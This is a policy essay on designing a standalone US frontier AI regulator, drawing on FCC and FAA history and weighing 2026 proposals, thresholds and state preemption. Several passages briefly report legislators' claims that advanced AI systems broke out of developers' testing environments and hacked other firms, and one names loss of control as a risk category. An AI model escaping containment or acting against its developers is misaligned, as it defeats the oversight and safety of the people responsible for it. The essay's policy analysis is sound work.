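# Designing a standalone AI regulator with lessons from communications and aviation agencies

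## How the aviation and communications regulators came about, and where AI oversight stands

In the United States, Congress has given the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) power to regulate radio, television, telephones, cable and satellites, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) power to regulate aircraft and the people who build, fly and maintain them. No agency has comparable powers over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2020, former officials, senators and the heads of AI companies have proposed new regulators for digital technology or for AI in particular, sometimes modeled on communications or aviation regulators.

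Most regulators do four things, and the FAA does all of them. It writes rules, such as the one that everyone aboard a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. It grants permission, and no airline may carry passengers in a new aircraft design until the agency has found that the design meets the rules. It inspects factories, airlines and repair shops. It punishes violations with fines or by withdrawing permission. These powers depend on one another. Without inspections, compliance relies on goodwill. A licence (official permission without which an activity is illegal) controls very little if the official who issues it can neither refuse it nor enforce its conditions, as happened with American radio in the 1920s.

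An ordinary government department can do all this work, and the Commerce Department at first did it for both radio and aviation. Congress has had several reasons for setting up separate bodies instead. A separate body can hire specialists and keep them on one subject for decades, while a department's leaders change with elections and have other business. It can also be free of a commerce department's duty to promote industry. And an elected government has an obvious interest in influencing some decisions, such as who may run a broadcasting station. Partly for that reason, Congress made some regulators independent agencies, set up so that elected leaders cannot direct their individual decisions. This weakens control by people whom voters can remove. A committee that Franklin Roosevelt appointed to study the executive branch complained in 1937 that such agencies had become a headless "fourth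 branch" of government.

### Radio

In April 1912 the *Titanic* sank while the radio operator on a nearby ship was asleep, and amateur transmitters garbled the first news of the disaster. The US Navy had complained for years that amateurs drowned out its signals. Four months after the sinking, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which made it illegal to transmit without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor (from 1913, the Secretary of Commerce). The drafters had ships and shore stations in mind. Broadcasting to the public took off only after 1920, and by the end of 1922 more than 500 stations were sharing a handful of wavelengths.

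Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce from 1921, tried to regulate radio under the old law. He called four national conferences between 1922 and 1925, at which broadcasters and equipment makers asked for more federal control, and he assigned wavelengths and operating hours largely with their consent. Court rulings then undermined this arrangement. Hoover had declined to renew the licence of the Intercity Radio Company, which ran a radiotelegraph station in New York, because he could find no wavelength on which it would not interfere with others. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington held that he had to issue the licence, though he could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

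Three years later, Hoover lost most of his remaining power over radio. The radio manufacturer Zenith held a licence that let its Chicago station broadcast for two hours a week on a shared frequency. Zenith moved the station, without permission, to a frequency that the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted, and in April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the 1912 Act gave the Secretary no power to enforce restrictions on frequency and hours. The acting attorney general came to the same view in July, and Hoover stopped trying to enforce them.

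Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months. Existing stations changed frequency, raised their power and lengthened their hours as they pleased. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the Supreme Court wrote of the result in its 1943 decision in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*.

Congress responded to the interference with the Radio Act of February 1927, which made licences temporary and gave a new five-member Federal Radio Commission the power to grant or refuse them. Hoover wanted the powers for his own Commerce Department, but several senators distrusted the idea of one cabinet member, who was also a likely presidential candidate, deciding who could speak on the radio. As a compromise, the Commission was to license stations for one year and then hand most of the work back to the department. Congress kept extending the arrangement and then made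 it permanent, so the handover never happened.

Some economists doubt that radio interference called for an agency. Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the interference in 1926 came from a lack of property rights. If the law had let stations own frequencies and sue trespassers, he argued, ordinary courts could have kept order. Thomas Hazlett later added that an Illinois court had begun to recognise such rights in late 1926, and that Congress stopped them from developing, which benefited established broadcasters and politicians who wanted influence over them. If they are right, radio needed some enforceable rule, but a licensing commission was only one way to provide it. The argument applies poorly to aircraft, because the danger is a badly built machine and a lawsuit comes only after people have died.

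Congress took the next step without an emergency to prompt it. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which mainly regulated railways, also oversaw telephone and telegraph companies, and a committee under Commerce Secretary Daniel Roper recommended putting all communications under one body. In February 1934, Roosevelt asked Congress to create that body. Congress passed the Communications Act in June, and the FCC replaced the Radio Commission.

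### Aviation

Aviation regulation followed a similar course, prompted by crashes rather than radio interference. In the early 1920s almost anyone could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Manufacturers and would-be airlines lobbied for federal licensing because accidents were frightening off passengers, insurers and investors. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow in 1925, after the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm and Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly attacked the military's handling of aviation. The board, too, recommended a civil aviation office. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Commerce Secretary responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, laying out airways and investigating accidents.

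The last two of those duties conflicted. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department, which ran the radio beacons that guided the flight, also investigated the crash and placed the blame elsewhere. A Senate committee led by Royal Copeland investigated separately and faulted the department's navigation aids and management. Airlines meanwhile wanted relief from ruinous bidding for airmail contracts. Both pressures contributed to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which moved aviation out of the Commerce Department and into an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority. Roosevelt split the Authority in 1940. Air traffic control and the enforcement of safety rules went back to Commerce, while the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares, kept the power to write safety rules.

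That division lasted until the airspace became crowded. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In April and May 1958, military jets hit airliners near Las Vegas and over Maryland, killing another 61 people. Civil and military controllers had been running separate systems in the same airspace, and the first passenger jets were about to enter service. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the Maryland collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act in August 1958. The act created an independent Federal Aviation Agency with authority over safety rules, their enforcement and all of the airspace.

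The Federal Aviation Agency was independent for less than a decade. Lyndon Johnson wanted one department to plan roads, railways, shipping and aviation together, and in April 1967 the agency became the Federal Aviation Administration inside the new Department of Transportation. In the same reorganisation, Congress moved accident investigation to a separate National Transportation Safety Board.

A department held licensing powers over radio for fifteen years and over aviation for twelve before Congress tried a separate body. Disasters and breakdowns determined when Congress acted, but the form of each agency depended more on politics, such as senators' distrust of Hoover or Johnson's wish for a single transport department.

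The two agencies now differ greatly in size and structure. The staff and budget figures below are approximate and are for fiscal year 2024.

| | FCC | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five commissioners with five-year terms, at most three from one party; the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks the chair | One administrator with a five-year term; the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
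| Location | Outside any department | Inside the Department of Transportation |
| Main powers | Licenses non-federal use of the radio spectrum, approves radio equipment, writes rules for telephone, cable and satellite companies, fines violators | Certifies aircraft, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, writes safety rules, grounds aircraft, fines violators, runs air traffic control |
| Staff | 1,500 | 45,000 |
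| Budget | $390 million | $20 billion |

Most of the FAA's staff and budget go to air traffic control. Its Aviation Safety office, the part that resembles an ordinary regulator, had between 7,000 and 8,000 staff and a budget of about $1.7 billion.

### AI oversight in December 2026

The closest thing to a federal AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It has none of the four powers described above, so it cannot make a binding rule, withhold permission, demand entry or fine anyone. New powers alone might not change much. The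 Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed federal gate for frontier releases and concluded that it would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

For its first fifteen months, the second Trump administration wanted as little AI regulation as possible. Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, prompted it to change course in the spring of 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from public use, and in May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues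 Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), called it a notable departure from the administration's earlier approach.

The order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", sets up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, NIST and White House officials had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the NSA director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after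 consulting the national cyber director and others. Selected outside organisations, called "trusted partners", may also get early access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that the government may ask these partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation in return.

An intelligence official makes the central decision using secret tests that cover only cyberattack ability. The FCC and the FAA publish draft rules and take comments on them. By contrast, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

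People disagree about how voluntary the system under Trump's order is. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of users at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of this administration, calls the result de facto licensing. The events it recounts partly support that reading, because a company that has watched a competitor lose two products has good reason to comply with a request. But applicants for FCC or FAA licenses are also told what they must show and have somewhere to appeal, and the public record shows no such standards or appeals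 process here.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and an executive order of the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with it in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control each company is to have under the accord: internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

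Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other members are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

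The task force appears to have little legal basis. Trump created it in a social media post, and neither the AP story nor ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) mentions a statute or an executive order. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time that Trump did not specify its powers. A body without authority from Congress cannot write binding rules for private companies. The task force's members keep the powers of their own offices, and Ferguson's might matter because the FTC can sue companies over deceptive claims, which could conceivably include a public promise about safety that a company broke. Clayton has said the group will review existing law and consider what Congress might do.

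The SI Force has so far used meetings and deadlines. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six signatories, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is also no clear penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Avani Desai, who heads the auditing firm Schellman, wrote in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same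 promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter terms, but the accord's wording confirms the omission.

Hoover was in a similar position in 1925. He ran the radio industry largely through conferences and consent, and the system held until one company found that it could break the terms without penalty. The SI Force has less legal authority than he had, but the export controls episode suggests that the government can hurt a company that refuses to cooperate, through means unrelated to the accord.

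Binding law on frontier AI comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, contains similar duties. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits in SB 315, according to the software vendor Airia. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the campaign group Transparency Coalition counts three states moving toward outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in these laws around published safety frameworks. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California carries out its statute will also matter outside the state.

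The states' laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order led to a Justice Department litigation task force and, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, a proceeding on AI reporting standards at the FCC, the communications regulator. The White House's 2026 legislative framework also asks Congress to preempt state laws, displacing them with federal law, and would add no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

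Congress has passed none of the main frontier AI bills before it:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 whose text is in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has provisions on CAISI, transparency and independent verification, and it would block state laws on AI model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.
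- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors from both parties on 23 July, takes up the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing in the Energy Department compulsory before release, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
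- The AI Kill Switch Act is, in the view of the Center for American Progress, another early attempt at some of the same problems.

AI incidents have begun to push lawmakers toward regulation, as crashes did in aviation. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a press release from Rep. Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Still, the June draft would work through CAISI, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would work through the Energy Department. Neither would create a standalone regulator, meaning a public body with its own statute, staff and powers whose main task is overseeing AI.

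### The idea of a new agency

That idea predates the current concern with frontier models and began with social media and search. In August 2020 Tom Wheeler, who had chaired the FCC under President Obama, proposed a Digital Platform Agency together with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, two veterans of communications and antitrust policy. They argued that antitrust suits and the FTC's case-by-case enforcement came too late for fast-moving digital markets, and that detailed rules like the old FCC's would be too rigid. Their agency would have developed behavioural codes with the industry and then enforced them.

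Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado turned a similar plan into a bill in May 2022. His Digital Platform Commission would have had five Senate-confirmed members, much like the FCC, and the power to write rules and impose penalties. A year later he reintroduced the bill with Senator Peter Welch and widened it to cover AI. Neither version became law.

Two days before that reintroduction, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Altman later dropped his support, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

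Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, revived the case in June 2026. In an essay reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wrote that frontier models should go through rigorous testing, as cars, airplanes and drugs do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail. Aircraft certification follows the same logic, but it is less clear that he was calling for an AI version of the FAA. The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would give "the government" authority to block or deter dangerous deployments and have developers share security details with "a designated agency", which could be CAISI or a new body. Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A self-interested proposal can still be sound, but the suspicion is reasonable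 because radio and airline companies also asked for regulation and had commercial reasons to want it.

OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. On 9 September 2026, it wrote to congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

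## What the law tells the regulator to do and whom it covers

A regulator's mandate is the part of its statute that states its purpose and the grounds on which it may make decisions. Congress gave the FCC and the FAA very different mandates. The FCC grants a broadcasting licence if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", which Congress has never defined. The FAA writes minimum safety standards for aircraft and must certify a design that meets them.

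### Broad and narrow mandates

Congress borrowed the FCC's phrase from the law on railways and public utilities and put it in the Radio Act of 1927, when the main worry was interference. A dispute over the radio networks later showed that the phrase could cover much more. By the late 1930s, NBC and CBS had bound most of the country's powerful stations to contracts that kept them from carrying rivals' programmes. In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licences to stations with such contracts, and to stations affiliated with a company that ran two networks, as NBC did. NBC sued, arguing that the Commission could regulate the engineering of radio but not its business. The Supreme Court ruled for the Commission in 1943, in the *National Broadcasting Co.* decision that also described the chaos of 1926. It held that Congress had given the FCC the job of directing radio traffic and also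 the "burden of determining the composition of that traffic". NBC sold one of its networks, which became ABC.

The FAA has much less room. An agency with the FCC's mandate could consider whether small airline seats are good for the public, but the FAA can consider only whether they are dangerous. In 2015 a passenger group, Flyers Rights, asked the FAA to stop airlines from shrinking seats, arguing that cramped rows caused discomfort and blood clots and could slow an evacuation. The FAA refused. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the agency did not have to regulate seat size for comfort or routine health. The court told the FAA to reconsider only evacuation, because it had relied on unpublished tests. The FAA refused again in 2018, saying that passengers get out of their seats faster than they can get through the exits. Later that year Congress ordered it to set whatever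 minimum seat dimensions safety required.

A broad mandate lasts longer than a narrow one. The FCC applied the same statutory wording to new technologies such as television and satellites, while the FAA needed a new law in 1968 before it could set aircraft noise standards. But a company under a broad mandate cannot easily predict what will count against it, and officials can use the vagueness for political ends. By contrast, a manufacturer whose aircraft meets the FAA's written standards has a strong claim to its certificate, whatever the administrator thinks of the company.

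Courts have also made broad mandates less useful than they were in 1943. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points to two Supreme Court decisions. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The FCC lost its net neutrality rules in January 2025, when an appeals court read the Communications Act for itself and disagreed with the agency. An AI regulator with only a public-interest clause would probably face the same challenge to its first major rule. AI Now recommends that Congress expressly give a new agency the power to interpret unclear terms, though it warns that a court could still find the delegation too broad.

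### The FAA's double duty

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 originally directed the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety, and for decades critics argued that the agency could not do both jobs well.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators as cargo without the caps that keep them from firing, and they fed a fire in a hold that had no smoke detector or extinguisher. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended both for such holds after a fire on another airliner in 1988, but the FAA declined to require them because it judged the cost too high. ValuJet, a discount airline, had grown from two aircraft to about fifty in under three years, and in February 1996 FAA staff had suggested re-examining its fitness to fly.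 The transportation secretary and the head of the FAA publicly vouched for the airline after the crash, but the FAA shut it down five weeks after the accident.

In October 1996 Congress removed the word "promotion" from the FAA's duties and made safety and security its highest priorities. The change was modest, since the statute still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. They said they were addressing "public perceptions" of a conflict between promotion and safety.

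Removing the FAA's duty to promote the industry was worthwhile, but the 1996 amendment did not by itself make inspectors stricter. In 1998 the FAA required fire detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds and gave airlines three years to fit them. The crash probably explains that rule better than the amendment does, since the FAA could have issued it under the old wording. In 2003 the agency started a programme that treated airlines as its customers. Four years later, an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying jets that were overdue for fatigue inspections.

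The leading AI bill revives a version of the double duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside evaluators would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FAA weighs costs and benefits when it writes a standard, but it does not let an aircraft fail the 90-second evacuation test because the aircraft would make travel cheaper. The bill would have evaluators weigh benefits against risk each time they assess a company, and a developer with a profitable model could always point to large benefits. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department exists largely to help American business, would have the final say on emergency orders.

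### Which harms to cover

The main AI proposals follow the FAA and confine the regulator to safety. In the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the obligations concern four categories of risk:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations, such as attacks on power grids
- loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and they cannot stop it
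- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three

Anthropic chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. It expects the list to change. For a risk to count as catastrophic, the FRONTIER Act also requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

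Such a mandate leaves out job losses, invasions of privacy and market concentration. It also leaves out harms that affect people one at a time. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred users, in separate conversations, to hurt themselves would probably fall outside the bill's definition.

Critics of a narrow mandate can point out that these harms are already happening, while the catastrophes mostly haven't happened. The AI Now Institute argues that the risks of an AI system depend closely on where people use it, which a regulator looking only at the largest models would miss. It also doubts that existing agencies can fill the gap, because fines from bodies like the FTC are little more than a routine expense for the biggest firms. The United States also has no general privacy statute for such an agency to enforce.

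On the other hand, a regulator that had to weigh effects on jobs against the risk of bioweapons would again be deciding by the public interest. People who can test a model for hacking ability have no special knowledge of labour markets, and every extra purpose gives officials another reason to delay a release or favour a company. Aviation offers some evidence for keeping the tasks separate. Congress moved safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board to the FAA in 1958. When it later decided that fare control had failed, it could therefore abolish the Board, at the end of 1984, and leave the safety regulator in place.

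A narrow mandate is easier to justify than a broad one for a regulator that can block models, because that power is easy to misuse. The case for it weakens if the same law stops other agencies and the states from addressing the issues the mandate leaves out. The FTC and the Justice Department already enforce privacy and competition law, and the new regulator could share what it learns with them. No agency has authority over job losses from new technology, and a regulator built around model testing would be poorly suited to take that on.

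### Which developers to cover

An AI law also has to distinguish the companies that train frontier models from the thousands that train smaller ones. Most proposals start with the amount of computing used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

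Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a supervised industry body like FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers. It would cover anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of income.

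The FRONTIER Act sets three levels of requirements for AI developers. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report on new models when it releases them and on serious incidents. A "large" developer, which over the past three years has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must retain a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts roughly five companies in the top group.

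A capability test would assess what the model can do, such as whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' own policies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Three invented developers show how much the choice matters:

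- Alder sells a popular chatbot. It trained its best model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $12 billion a year from AI and spends $9 billion a year on research.
- Birch is a research laboratory with rich backers and nothing to sell. It used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns nothing and spends $700 million a year.
- Cedar has 40 employees, earns $10 million a year and spends $40 million. Its efficient biology model took the 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above, and it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

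| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covered | Not covered, because it has no revenue and spends under $1 billion a year | Not covered |
| Thomas | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless the regulator designates it |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, top level | Covered, lowest level only | Not covered |
| Capability test | Covered if its model is dangerous | Covered if its model is dangerous | Covered, if someone runs the test |

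Birch falls outside Anthropic's test because of its finances, although its model is twenty times over the computing threshold. It also stays at the lowest level of the FRONTIER Act. Its spending of $2.1 billion in three years is more than double the amount set for a large developer, but the bill also requires a large developer to have revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* credits the bill with closing the loophole for rich laboratories without revenue, but the bill closes it only for the lightest duties.

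Cedar is the harder case. It used about a third of the computing power specified in Anthropic's threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of the amount in the other two. Critics of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost more than $100 million, likewise argued that it might capture routine development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Thomas would allow case-by-case designation, but he means it for companies plainly set up to evade the rules, and Cedar is merely efficient. Anthropic's earlier plan, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, included performance on evaluations among its criteria but would also have exempted start-ups, so it would not have covered Cedar either.

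Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would base coverage on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. The regulator could then examine the whole company, including how it guards its secrets and whether insiders could sabotage its safety systems. This would reach Birch if the spending threshold were low enough, but it would do nothing about Cedar.

The case for sparing small firms is that testing is expensive and most small models are harmless. A statement from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, praises the bill for letting "smaller innovators" build technology without needless federal paperwork. In aviation, by contrast, a small company that wants to sell a conventional passenger aeroplane needs a type certificate (the FAA's finding that a design meets the safety rules), just as Boeing does. The rules are lighter for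 small aircraft because fewer people can die in them. The comparison has limits, because anyone can recognise an aeroplane by sight, but no one can tell Cedar's model from any other without testing it.

A capability test cannot work alone, because the regulator would have to know the result before it knew whom it could order to take the test. Congress could get around this by requiring a short, cheap screening test for models above a fairly low computing level, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, and imposing full obligations for any model that fails it, whatever its developer earns. Some harmless firms would bear a small cost, and a dangerous model below that level would still escape regulation unless the regulator could designate it on other evidence.

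The law also has to let the regulator lower the computing threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing for the same ability, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous models should tend to fall. The FRONTIER Act requires the official in charge to consider efficiency but only allows that official to raise the thresholds. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* asks the sponsors to reverse this, and it is hard to see a good argument against at least allowing changes in both directions. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria every year and expects that a capability threshold may become necessary. Thomas would let the supervising agency draw the boundary because established companies would draw it to suit themselves.

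### Internal, open-weight and foreign models

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer publishes its report when it makes a model available to outsiders. If Birch used its model only to speed up its own research, it would have to report only serious incidents. Large developers, unlike Birch, would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend internal use at any covered developer, but might not know what Birch was running.

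The danger from internal models justifies more than that. A company's most capable model is often unreleased, and Representative Sara Jacobs, announcing a rival bill in November, said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other firms. Anthropic proposes that developers' risk reports include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Thomas goes further and would require internal models to pass safety evaluations before use. But a developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so some use must come before approval. The FAA handles the same problem with prototypes by issuing experimental certificates, which let a new design fly under restrictions on where it may go and who may be aboard.

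Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it cannot take the model back. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a change that calls for a new risk assessment. An emergency order would cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The assessment before release therefore matters far more than it does for a model that runs on its developer's own computers.

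Thomas would put the burden on companies that offer open-weight models to others. The supervising agency would keep a registry of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and these companies could deploy only registered models. They would also have to attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. Cloud providers and large businesses would probably comply, but a person with a private server could ignore the registry.

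He proposes similar controls for foreign models that run on their developers' own computers. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer such a model in the United States until its American version had a certificate. He concedes that determined individuals would get around this, but business customers account for most of the use and much of the risk. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. The FCC has used a comparable control at the point of sale. Since 2022 it has refused to authorise new equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Unlike telephone equipment, though, model weights do not have to pass through importers and shops.

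In the long run, Thomas favours an idea from Google that each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Aviation authorities already work roughly this way. The FAA accepts much of the European regulator's work on Airbus aircraft, and Europe does the same for Boeing. That trust rests on a 1944 treaty and decades of similar standards. It weakened after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, when European officials insisted on their own review. The United States and China have no comparable basis for trust on AI.

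### Whether federal law should displace state law

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, so a federal statute would have to settle what happens to those laws. It could let states add protections or bar them from doing so.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating in three areas: publication of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the three state laws, and according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsors' summary lists all three laws among those the bill would override. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The June draft that preceded the bill would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) criticised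 for applying to start-ups and leading laboratories alike.

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would burden developers without making anyone safer. Ball, in his draft statute, adds that rules on design and training burden start-ups and open-source projects most, and he would let states keep regulating how people use AI. The argument is persuasive for design rules, because a developer normally sells the same model in every state. Aviation law is largely federal for a similar reason, although injured passengers can still sue under state law. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a night-time ban on jet take-offs in Burbank, California, because differing local curfews would have disrupted traffic across the country.

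Uniform rules are worth less if they are weak. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then would limit it to the functions that Congress takes over. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes the same position in nearly identical words, so the two should not count as independent judgments. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

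When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also barred states from writing their own. A federal appeals court struck down that bar in 2019, holding that the agency could not give up its authority over broadband and still use it against the states. California's net neutrality law survived. Congress has more freedom than an agency and could lawfully displace state law without replacing it.

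The FRONTIER Act would create a gap between state and federal rules, at least for a time. Its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identified another risk: if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, perhaps on free speech grounds, the ban on state rules could remain. Congress could fix both problems by keeping each state rule in force until its federal counterpart takes effect, and restoring it if a court strikes that counterpart down.

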